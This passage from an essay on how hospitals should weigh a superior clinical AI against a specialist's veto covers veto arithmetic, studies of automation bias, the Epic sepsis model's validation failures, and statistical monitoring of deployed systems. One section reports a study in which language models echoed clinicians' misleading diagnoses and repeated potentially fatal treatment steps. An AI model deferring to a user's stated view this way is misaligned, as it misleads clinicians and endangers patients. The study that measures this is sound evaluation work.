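In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases where the right answer later becomes known, the system and the specialist give the same right answer in 760 and the same wrong answer in 40. They disagree in the other 200, where only the system is right in 140, only the specialist in 40, and neither in 20. Overall, the system is right in 900 cases and the specialist in 800. Someone who could always pick the right answer whenever either gave it would be right in 940.

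The system is less reliable when the specialist disagrees with it. It is right in 760 of the 800 cases where they agree (95 percent), but in only 140 of the 200 where they disagree (70 percent). The specialist is right in only 20 percent of disagreements. A specialist who disagrees with the system should therefore trust it less than its overall record suggests, but still far more than her own answer.

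If the hospital follows the system except where the specialist vetoes it, the number of right decisions is

900 + s − a

where s is the number of vetoed cases in which she alone is right, and a is the number in which the system alone is right. So a veto helps only where the specialist is right more often than the system among the cases she vetoes. A specialist with a mediocre overall record could pass this test if she knew when to speak up, and a brilliant one could fail it.

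If the specialist vetoes half the disagreements at random, she rejects about 70 of the system's 140 right answers and corrects the system in 20 of the 40 cases where only she is right. The number of patients who get the right treatment falls from 900 without a veto to 850. To do better than the system alone, she must be more than 3.5 times as likely to veto when she is right as when the system is, because the system is right in 3.5 times as many of these cases.

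| Rule for the 200 disagreements | Right decisions in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always follow the specialist | 800 |
| Specialist vetoes half at random | 850 |
| Always follow the system | 900 |
| Specialist vetoes 30 of the 40 cases where she is right and 20 of the 140 where the system is | 910 |
| Always choose whichever is right | 940 |

Even the discerning specialist in the fourth row adds only ten right decisions. If she had rejected 50 of the system's right answers instead of 20, her vetoes would have caused a net loss of 20 right decisions. The test also gets harder to pass as the system improves. If the system alone were right in 170 disagreements and the specialist alone in ten, her vetoes would help only if she were more than 17 times as likely to veto when she was right as when the system was right.

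### The argument that doctors will make a better system worse

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three colleagues argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task such as diagnosing, choosing tests or prescribing, doctors who correct it will add more errors than they remove. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. In an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel reasoned that if an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to be making a mistake than catching one.

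Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the essay's argument that doctors would use a veto over AI poorly because they distrust algorithms and lose skill as they come to rely on them. The article also compares medicine with chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and programs. But in chess the whole position is on the board, so the human partner never knows a fact that the program lacks, whereas a doctor sometimes does.

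Two of the four have a direct financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online primary-care company that uses AI, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in health care, and complains that JAMA's press release described an opinion piece as a peer-reviewed study. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. Doctors have a stake too. Aeon's *Who should decide the role of AI in the future of medicine?* remarks that they naturally want to believe they are irreplaceable.

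### Experiments on doctors working with AI

The essay relies heavily on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. People working with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. As Emanuel and colleagues say, combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

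Those experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. The same team has since built a meta-analysis that updates itself, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports much the same pattern in 1,955 results. Only 171 of them tested the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better partner. Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artefact. When people and an AI are about equally good, the higher scorer in a small experiment has probably been lucky, and the combination is compared with that lucky score. The results also varied widely between experiments.

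Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 52 health care studies and found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. A team can improve on the doctor and still do worse than the AI, which helps explain why reviews of the field can be so positive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from teaming. Most also measured short-term performance on a task rather than patient outcomes.

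Goh and colleagues ran two of the most cited trials. In the first, the 2024 trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone far outscored physicians who worked without it. Yet according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score only two percentage points higher than those who couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. We can't tell from the scores whether physicians gained so little because they rejected GPT-4's advice or because they never asked it the right question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compares this trial with the later one, which tested decisions about patient care as information arrived in stages. In that trial, GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

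In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI outperformed 78 percent of them on one measure and 90 percent on another, yet showing them its output did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose Harvard team ran the study, attributes this to automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. He described the work at a meeting reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

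In most of this research, doctors see the AI's advice and then make the final decision. Emanuel and colleagues are right that this arrangement tends to waste the advantage of a better AI. But the average results don't show how a narrower veto would perform, such as one that lets specialists overrule the AI only if they name a fact missing from the record.

### Replies from Wachter, the AMA and others

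Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and is one of the essay's targets, predicted in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care would come from doctors aided by AI, and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he now concedes that the human sometimes makes the result worse. But he warns of what he calls the doorman fallacy, the expectation that automatic doors would make doormen redundant. Luxury buildings still employ doormen because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Doctors likewise have other work, which includes telling patients that they are dying and helping them choose. That is a good reason to keep doctors, but they could do both without the power to overrule a recommendation.

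Wachter's more practical suggestion is to extend trust in steps, as Waymo did with its driverless taxis (KevinMD, *Gradually then suddenly*, 2026). He sorts uses of AI by feasibility and risk, and in Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* he puts diagnosis among the uses that are risky and hard to get right.

The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that physicians stay in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". He also asked, in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. This argument doesn't really answer Emanuel's essay, because deciding whether to give hydrocortisone is one of the tasks the essay describes. Whyte's stronger objections are that many of the studies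 were simulations and that some contradict the thesis. The cardiologist Eric Topol likewise says that AI's superiority in real medicine "remains unproven". Emanuel accepts that more studies in real clinics are needed, and blames the lack of them on unsettled liability and payment rules.

A reader commenting on Prasad's post makes what may be the best objection, that test cases have been cleared of contradictions and so leave a physician little to correct. Real records contain mistakes that doctors have copied from one note to the next, and the commenter claims to have seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. Tidy cases would therefore make s, the number of good vetoes, look smaller than it would be on a ward. The size of this effect is unknown, since a doctor in a hurry may miss the same mistakes.

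### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

A specialist with a veto will miss some of the 40 cases that only she could have corrected if she accepts the system's wrong answers, and she will lose some of the 140 if she rejects its right ones.

Automation bias leads to the first mistake. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Experience helped, but even these readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The invented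 system would make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40, and people might be even less watchful with an AI that rarely erred.

Training physicians to use AI doesn't seem to stop its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave ChatGPT's advice on six written cases to physicians who had taken a course in using AI. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. This group scored about 73 percent, compared with about 85 percent for the group whose advice was all sound. The gap overstates how much the errors misled physicians, because the second group also had good advice on the three cases where the first group's was wrong. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

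Lack of time makes the bias worse. *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises the work of the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who argues that rushed clinicians can't give each recommendation the scrutiny that oversight relies on, especially in poorly funded hospitals.

The second mistake comes from algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's advice even after being told it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Medical Economics reports that about three quarters of studies on the subject have found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The two tendencies don't cancel out, because the same specialist can reject good advice about steroids when she feels sure of herself and accept bad advice about an unfamiliar drug when she doesn't.

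She may also become worse at the task she is supposed to check. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which these doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, the specialist alone will be right in fewer cases the longer she works with the system. Emanuel himself points out that hospitals will still need doctors who can manage without AI during a power failure or a cyberattack.

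### When the specialist's opinion changes the system's

So far the example has assumed that the system reaches its answer independently, but a language model may not if the specialist tells it what she thinks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. Each model answered alone, and then again after seeing a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and being told to do its own analysis.

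The models named the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when the clinician's list included it, though in some cases they may have just copied it. When the list omitted it, they named it 5.4 points less often on average, but GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost none. The misleading lists also proposed harmful next steps. Of the steps that other clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 percent and Gemini 3 Pro, on its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1 percent.

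So if the specialist types that she intends to give hydrocortisone and then asks for advice, she may get her own opinion back and take it for confirmation. Such agreement is worth much less than the 95 percent in the example. The simplest protection is for her to get the system's answer before telling it her opinion. If she has already told it, she can say she is unsure, since prompts that signalled a clinician's uncertainty restored the lost accuracy in the three models Lopez and colleagues tried. They also ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1 to 5.3 percent.

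### Deferring, seeking a second opinion and keeping a veto

Philosophers have mostly discussed the same choice without numbers. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) divide the literature into three positions and reject each as a general rule.

Bjerring and Busch hold that a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with that of a superior AI. They regret this because they think it undermines patient-centred medicine. They allow that a doctor's unspoken know-how may excuse her for departing from the AI's advice, but say she must justify doing so. Grote and Berens reach a milder conclusion by considering a dermatologist and an algorithm that are equally confident in different diagnoses. Deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to them because its developers have probably trained and validated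 it on the opinions of several experts.

Kempt and Nagel think a doctor should suspend judgement and consult a second physician whenever an AI contradicts her diagnosis. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and an AI cannot do. But a doctor who suspends judgement about whether a patient needs hydrocortisone is still making a treatment decision, because the patient goes without the drug until someone gives it.

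Many ethical and legal guidelines give doctors the right to overrule a medical AI. Pozzi and colleagues complain that these guidelines rarely specify when a doctor should do so. They also point out that overruling a machine can hurt people. In 2015, staff at the Alton Towers theme park overrode a computerised safety system on a rollercoaster, and the resulting crash seriously injured five people. Comparable cases in medicine are hard to find, perhaps because few researchers have looked for them.

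Pozzi and colleagues give the example of a stable 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full course of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to watch and wait, partly because the patient is afraid of bleeding again. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement might lead the doctor to a short course of treatment, which neither had proposed. They object to treating either the AI or the doctor as an authority, by which they mean a source whose word replaces the other evidence instead of adding to it.

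That is good advice when a compromise exists and the two are about equally reliable, as Pozzi and colleagues assume. It helps less when the system has proved superior. The specialist can treat the system's output as one more piece of evidence and still conclude that the evidence favors following it, because 70 percent against 20 is a large difference. A compromise can also be worse than either option. Half a dose of hydrocortisone might be too little to resolve the shock but enough to weaken the man's defenses.

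### What only the specialist may know

The best reason to veto the system's recommendation is a fact the system didn't have. WBUR's *What the next generation of doctors needs to know about AI* (2025) describes how Raja-Elie Abdulnour, an intensive-care physician in Boston, was about to narrow a patient's antibiotics after a test indicated streptococcal pneumonia. Then he remembered that the same patient had had the same test result months earlier, and that treating that infection hadn't worked. He asked OpenEvidence whether the new result could be left over from the earlier infection. It answered yes, and he checked its references and kept the broader antibiotics. The patient recovered enough to come off the ventilator, and later tests confirmed the decision.

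A system with access to the whole record might have found that earlier admission. Doctors have a more lasting advantage with information that nobody writes down. The neurologist Lee Schwamm told the New York Times that he has learned to read subtle signs in patients that are hard to put into words, and that a chatbot can't extract this information itself (*A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*). The specialist might notice that the man's skin has become mottled since the morning, or that a pump has been delivering less noradrenaline than the chart shows. His wife might tell the specialist that he would rather die than live dependent on others. That preference may make 30-day survival the wrong thing to maximise, even if the system's forecast is right.

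When the system is missing a clinical finding, the specialist should enter it and run the system again. If the two forecasts then match, the disagreement is resolved. If the system has no field for a finding such as mottled skin, or its training records seldom included it, she has grounds for a veto, because the system could not have taken the finding into account. Being more worried by the rising noradrenaline dose than reassured by the falling lactate is not sufficient grounds. The system already has both numbers, and a better track record than hers would show that it weighs them better than she does.

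### Rules a hospital could adopt

A hospital can start by having the specialist record her decision before she sees the system's, and by withholding her decision from the system. This protects her from automation bias, keeps her from influencing the system's answer, and gives her regular practice at deciding alone. It takes extra time, and the hospital still needs a rule for the disagreements that remain.

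One such rule is to follow the system unless the specialist vetoes it with a written reason. The hospital could accept only reasons the system can't already have taken into account, such as a mistake in the record, a sign at the bedside or something the patient wants. If she vetoed the system for such reasons in 30 of the 40 cases where she is right and only 20 of the 140 where it is right, she would reach the 910 in the table, but nobody has shown that this would happen. Tired doctors might also accept wrong advice to avoid writing a reason, so the form should take a minute or less.

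Some systems already decide within limits. UpDoc, which American regulators cleared in 2025, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the target and the limits, and the system can withhold its advice or tell the patient to seek help. Insulin suits this arrangement because a blood-sugar reading soon shows whether a dose was poor, and the next dose can correct it. Clinicians cannot tell as quickly whether a decision about steroids in septic shock was right.

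Kempt and Nagel propose another rule, which sends disagreements to a third reader. In the example, one of the two answers is right in 180 of the 200 disagreements. If the third reader picks the right one with probability q, the total number of correct answers is 760 + 180q, which beats the system's 900 only if q is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. Another specialist with the same training will often side with her colleague for the same mistaken reasons, and will then fall well short of that threshold. She has a better chance if she examines the patient herself and doesn't know which answer came from the machine. Pozzi and colleagues add that she might propose yet another treatment, and that finding her takes time.

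A hospital can also let the system refer cases it is uncertain about. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the X-rays it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its output only when they were unsure themselves. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care in which an AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21 percent of cases, even though the complaints were simple.

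Referring cases to the specialist, like giving her a veto, helps only if she is right more often than the system on those cases. Suppose the system refers 200 of the 1,000 cases, and would have been right in 140 of them. If the specialist is right in 150, the total number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 910. If she is right in only 130, perhaps because the cases are hard for everyone, it falls to 890. Referral also fails when the system is confidently wrong, as it could be about hydrocortisone if it learned from millions of confounded records.

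### Decisions that nobody can undo

All of these totals count one mistake as no worse than another. Suppose instead that the system recommends ending a patient's life support and the specialist wants to continue. If the proportions in the example hold, the system is right in 140 such disagreements and wrong in 60. Let L be the harm of ending life support wrongly, and D the harm of continuing it wrongly. Following the system does less harm overall only if

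60L < 140D

so L would have to be less than about 2.3 times D. The death of someone who would have recovered is surely more than 2.3 times as bad as some further days of futile treatment, even allowing for the suffering those days can involve. The hospital should therefore continue life support while the two disagree, although the system is more likely to be right.

The same reasoning applies if the specialist wants to stop and the system's forecast favors continuing. She is right in only 40 of 200 disagreements, so the case for waiting is even stronger. An irreversible step should therefore require both to agree, which in effect gives the system a veto over the specialist as well. Even when they agree, both are wrong in 40 of 800 cases. They are especially likely to share a mistake about life support, because the system may have learned from the deaths of patients whose doctors gave up too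 early.

Requiring agreement works only if waiting is the safer option, so it doesn't help with hydrocortisone, where neither giving nor withholding the drug is safe. If a trial had shown that patients like him did better when the system had the final say on steroids, the specialist should withhold the drug unless she could name something the system hadn't been given. No such trial exists, so the decision should remain hers.

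## How errors would be detected once the system is in use

Even while the specialist makes the final decision, the system's advice will influence how she treats hundreds of patients. Some of that advice will be wrong, and the hospital may struggle to find out which. If she follows advice to withhold hydrocortisone and the man with septic shock dies, the advice may still have been right, since the system forecast that 29 in every 100 such patients would die without the drug. If he lives, he might have recovered sooner with it. Nobody will see how he would have fared on the other treatment, as with the patients in the training records.

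### Errors that show and errors that don't

Some errors are much easier to find than others.

| When the error shows | Invented example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The system recommends ten times the normal dose of noradrenaline | A nurse or pharmacist notices the dose |
| Late | The system reads a lung tumour on an X-ray as pneumonia | A scan several months later |
| Only in aggregate | The system's advice on steroids raises deaths from 30 to 32 percent among patients with liver failure | A comparison of thousands of patients |
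| Never | Every hospital withholds hydrocortisone from a kind of patient whom it would help | Nothing, because no such patient receives the drug |

The specialist at the bedside can be expected to catch only errors that are immediately apparent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between people who correct single outputs as they appear and people who study a system's results over days or weeks. It adds that finding errors depends on how detectable they are and on the skill of the person looking. A superhuman system would probably make few obvious mistakes, so most of its harmful errors would show only across many cases or not at all.

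### How many cases it takes

Suppose specialists review n of the system's recommendations and find no harmful error. If the true rate of harmful errors is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean review would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

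p ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no harmful errors in 100 cases, the system could still be making one in 3 percent of its recommendations. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no harmful errors found. This assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful error they see. If they recognise only half, they need 60,000 cases.

Counting deaths doesn't depend on anyone's ability to recognise an error, but it takes even more patients. Suppose two groups of n patients have true death rates p₁ and p₂. The difference between the observed rates then has a standard error of

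√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a rise in deaths from 10 to 10.5 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.184 / 0.000025, or about 58,000 patients in each group.

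Suppose the hospital treats 400 patients with septic shock a year, and 30 percent of them normally die. It would need 75 years to collect 30,000 cases for review, and 290 years to collect two groups of 58,000. If it compared the year before it introduced the system with the year after, it could reliably detect only a rise in the death rate to about 39 percent, or nearly 40 extra deaths. A single hospital can therefore discover a gross fault but can't rule out a rarer or subtler one.

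A national registry that collected records from 200 such hospitals would receive 80,000 cases a year, so it would have 30,000 in less than five months and 116,000 in about a year and a half. But at 20 minutes per case, one specialist working full-time would need about six years to review 30,000 cases.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis prediction program for years before a large independent study found that it performed poorly. Epic Systems, which later helped to build Comet, released the program, called the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. It scored every inpatient from 0 to 100 and updated the score several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported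 an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which means a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it about four times in five.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67 percent) at the threshold the hospital used for alerts. Yet it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model was most useful when it flagged patients whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics. It did so in 183 cases, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

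Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis and didn't need an alert.

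Three years later, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, 2024) measured how much the model depended on such clues. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and removed later predictions step by step.

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
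| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Only those before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The last figure may slightly understate the model's performance, because the researchers used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis often stayed longer and so had more time to reach a high one. The model also had less data for earlier predictions. But the fall from 0.87 is so large that the model can't have been giving doctors much warning.

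Epic objected that the 2021 study had defined sepsis differently, had not calibrated the model for Michigan's patients, and had ignored two published studies of its performance (Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*). Karandeep Singh, who helped to lead the study, agreed that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but thought that definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. The calibration objection is only partly convincing, because rescaling the scores can't change the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Refitting the model to local data could have improved the ranking, however. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

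Doctors and nurses who used the model every day could not easily notice any of this. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, they see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge accuracy across a whole population. An alert for a patient already on antibiotics looks like a success. When the model misses a patient, no alert appears, and the doctor who eventually diagnoses sepsis may never look up the earlier scores.

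Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. It released the new version in August 2022. The new model uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model. The new model performed almost as well when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

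False alarms are still common. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also can't give a reliable score without a blood count, and at Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the definition within an hour of arriving and before a count was available. The study did not test whether the model saves lives.

The first large multicentre test of the new version appeared three and a half years after its release. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new model. But more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one, four years after the study critical of it.

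### When patients, practice or records change

A system that passes every test when it is introduced can get worse without anyone altering it. One cause is dataset shift, a change in patients, practice or recording that makes the training data a poor guide to present cases. COVID-19 caused an abrupt shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the old Epic model's alerts before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The share of inpatients flagged each day rose from 9 percent three weeks before to 21 percent three weeks after. By then the hospitals had 43 percent more alerts, despite having 35 percent fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

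The researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But many of the procedures that followed an alert were designed for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment.

Slower changes may attract no complaints. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports that a sepsis model developed on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 performed worse on patients from 2017 to 2019. In every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A doctor is unlikely to notice such a decline over nine years.

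The way patient data are measured and recorded can also change. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists new batches of reagents, new analysers and different coding practices among the causes. If the hospital's laboratory bought an analyser that gave slightly higher lactate readings than the old one, the system might rate every patient as slightly sicker from then on.

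Hospitals could find such changes by comparing the system's forecasts with actual deaths, but waiting for deaths is slow, so researchers have tried to detect the changes from incoming data alone. A program compares recent patients with those on whom the developers tested the system, and raises an alarm if the groups differ by more than chance would explain. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes a test of this approach on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The program detected shifts caused by changes in patients' age and background, the type of hospital, where patients came from, and laboratory tests. Retraining the model after each detected shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

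An alarm can go off even when the system has not become worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, distinguishes between changes that a statistical test can detect, changes that affect the model's calculation, and changes that make its results worse. If new monitors recorded temperature to two decimal places instead of one, a test could detect the change even though it hardly affected the system's advice. The system could also become worse without setting off an alarm, if its average forecast stayed the same while its forecasts became too low for women and too high for men. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating medical AI, therefore recommends checking subgroups separately.

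When outcomes are available, a hospital can watch for a small but persistent excess of deaths with a cumulative sum, one of the methods surveyed in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. For month t,

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Oₜ − Eₜ − k)

where O is the number of deaths, E is the number the system forecast, and k is an allowance for chance. Suppose the system forecasts 10 deaths a month, k is 1, and the actual numbers are 12, 13, 11 and 14. None of these is remarkable alone, but C rises to 1, 3, 3 and then 6. A hospital that had set its alarm at 5 would investigate in the fourth month. So low a setting would also cause frequent false alarms, so the hospital would have to weigh those against the delay in finding a real fault.

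According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, most AI tools in clinical use are never systematically re-evaluated. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting such tools, gives an example of a monitoring plan in which staff would check the system every quarter and validate it again if the share of patients with the condition shifted by more than 10 percent or the AUC fell below 0.72.

### When correct warnings look like false alarms

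A rule that relies on the AUC can mislead a hospital once doctors act on the system's output, for reasons explained in the section on learning from records. A forecast can cause the death it predicts, and a correct warning can count as a false alarm because doctors prevented the event, which can badly distort the figures.

Suppose a program flags 100 of 1,000 patients because their blood pressure is likely to collapse. Without treatment, 40 of those patients and 20 of the other 900 would collapse. Doctors treat all the flagged patients and prevent 30 collapses.

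| | If doctors ignored the warnings | When doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who collapse | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who collapse | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of all collapses that the program flagged | 67% | 33% |

The program is as good as before, but it now appears to miss two thirds of collapses, and nine out of ten warnings look false. A hospital that judged the program by these figures might switch it off even though it was preventing half of all collapses.

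Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction. If C is the change in the overall rate of collapse that the program causes and F is the share of patients it flags, then

true rate among flagged patients = observed rate − C/F

In this example, the program lowers the overall rate from 6 to 3 percent, so C is −0.03. F is 0.1, and dividing 0.03 by 0.1 gives 0.30. The true rate is therefore calculated as 0.10 + 0.30, or 40 percent, which is correct. In simulations, the observed accuracy of alerts was off by about 65 percent when the program led doctors to treat an extra 16 percent of patients, and the correction removed nearly all of that error.

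C is hard to estimate. Ansari and colleagues calculate it from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it, so any confounding in the estimated treatment effect carries over into the correction. The system and the specialist disagree about this effect for hydrocortisone. The method also covers only programs that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors through alerts alone.

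The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 study of the new Epic model counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that an alert might prompt a doctor to do both, which would help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look correct. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which is somewhat reassuring. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model, so the comparison can't show what the rate would be without alerts.

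### Comparisons that still work

The most reliable remedy is to withhold the system's advice at random. For a small share of patients, the system would calculate and store its advice without showing it to the specialist. Because these patients would be chosen at random, any lasting difference in deaths between them and the other patients would be due to the advice. If the 200 hospitals withheld it for 5 percent of their patients with septic shock, or 4,000 a year, they could reliably detect a difference of about two percentage points within a year. The single hospital would withhold it for only 20 patients a year and would learn almost nothing. As in the trial proposed earlier, the hospitals would learn faster by randomising only the cases where the system and the specialist disagree.

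Withholding the system's advice is ethical only while experts are undecided about whether it helps. Ansari and colleagues point out that once a tool has become part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk. Experts are still undecided about hydrocortisone, so hospitals could justify withholding advice on it today. If a trial showed that the advice saved lives, hospitals could justify withholding it only where doubt remained, such as for patients the trial had left out or for a new version of the system.

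Hospitals can also introduce the system at different times and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Suppose the death rate falls from 34 to 31 percent in hospitals that start this year, and from 33 to 32 percent in those that will start next year. Since the rate fell by one point without the system, the system probably accounts for two of the three points. Choosing the order at random keeps the most enthusiastic or best-staffed hospitals from all going first. Even then, a lack of improvement wouldn't prove that the advice was bad, since doctors might be ignoring it.

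Patients at the waiting hospitals go without a system that may be better than their doctors. The delay is easy to defend if the developers couldn't install the system everywhere at once, or if nobody yet knows whether it helps. But if the early results clearly show benefit, the other hospitals shouldn't wait just to complete the comparison, and if they show harm, the early hospitals should stop using the system. The comparison also ends once every hospital has the system, so it can't detect later faults.

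To keep checking for errors, a hospital could have specialists decide a random sample of cases without the system. Unlike a trial limited to decisions in doubt, the sample would include cases in which everyone assumes the system is right, so it could expose an error nobody suspected. It would also keep some records free of the system's influence and give specialists practice.

The drawback is that the hospital knowingly gives these patients the less reliable decision-maker. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system was right in 900 and the specialist in 800, so leaving 50 cases to specialists would cause about five additional wrong decisions. That may be acceptable for choices that doctors can correct the next day, such as the dose of a mild painkiller, provided patients have been told and can refuse. It would be very hard to defend for decisions about steroids in septic shock once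 a trial had shown that the system was better.

### Planted cases with known answers

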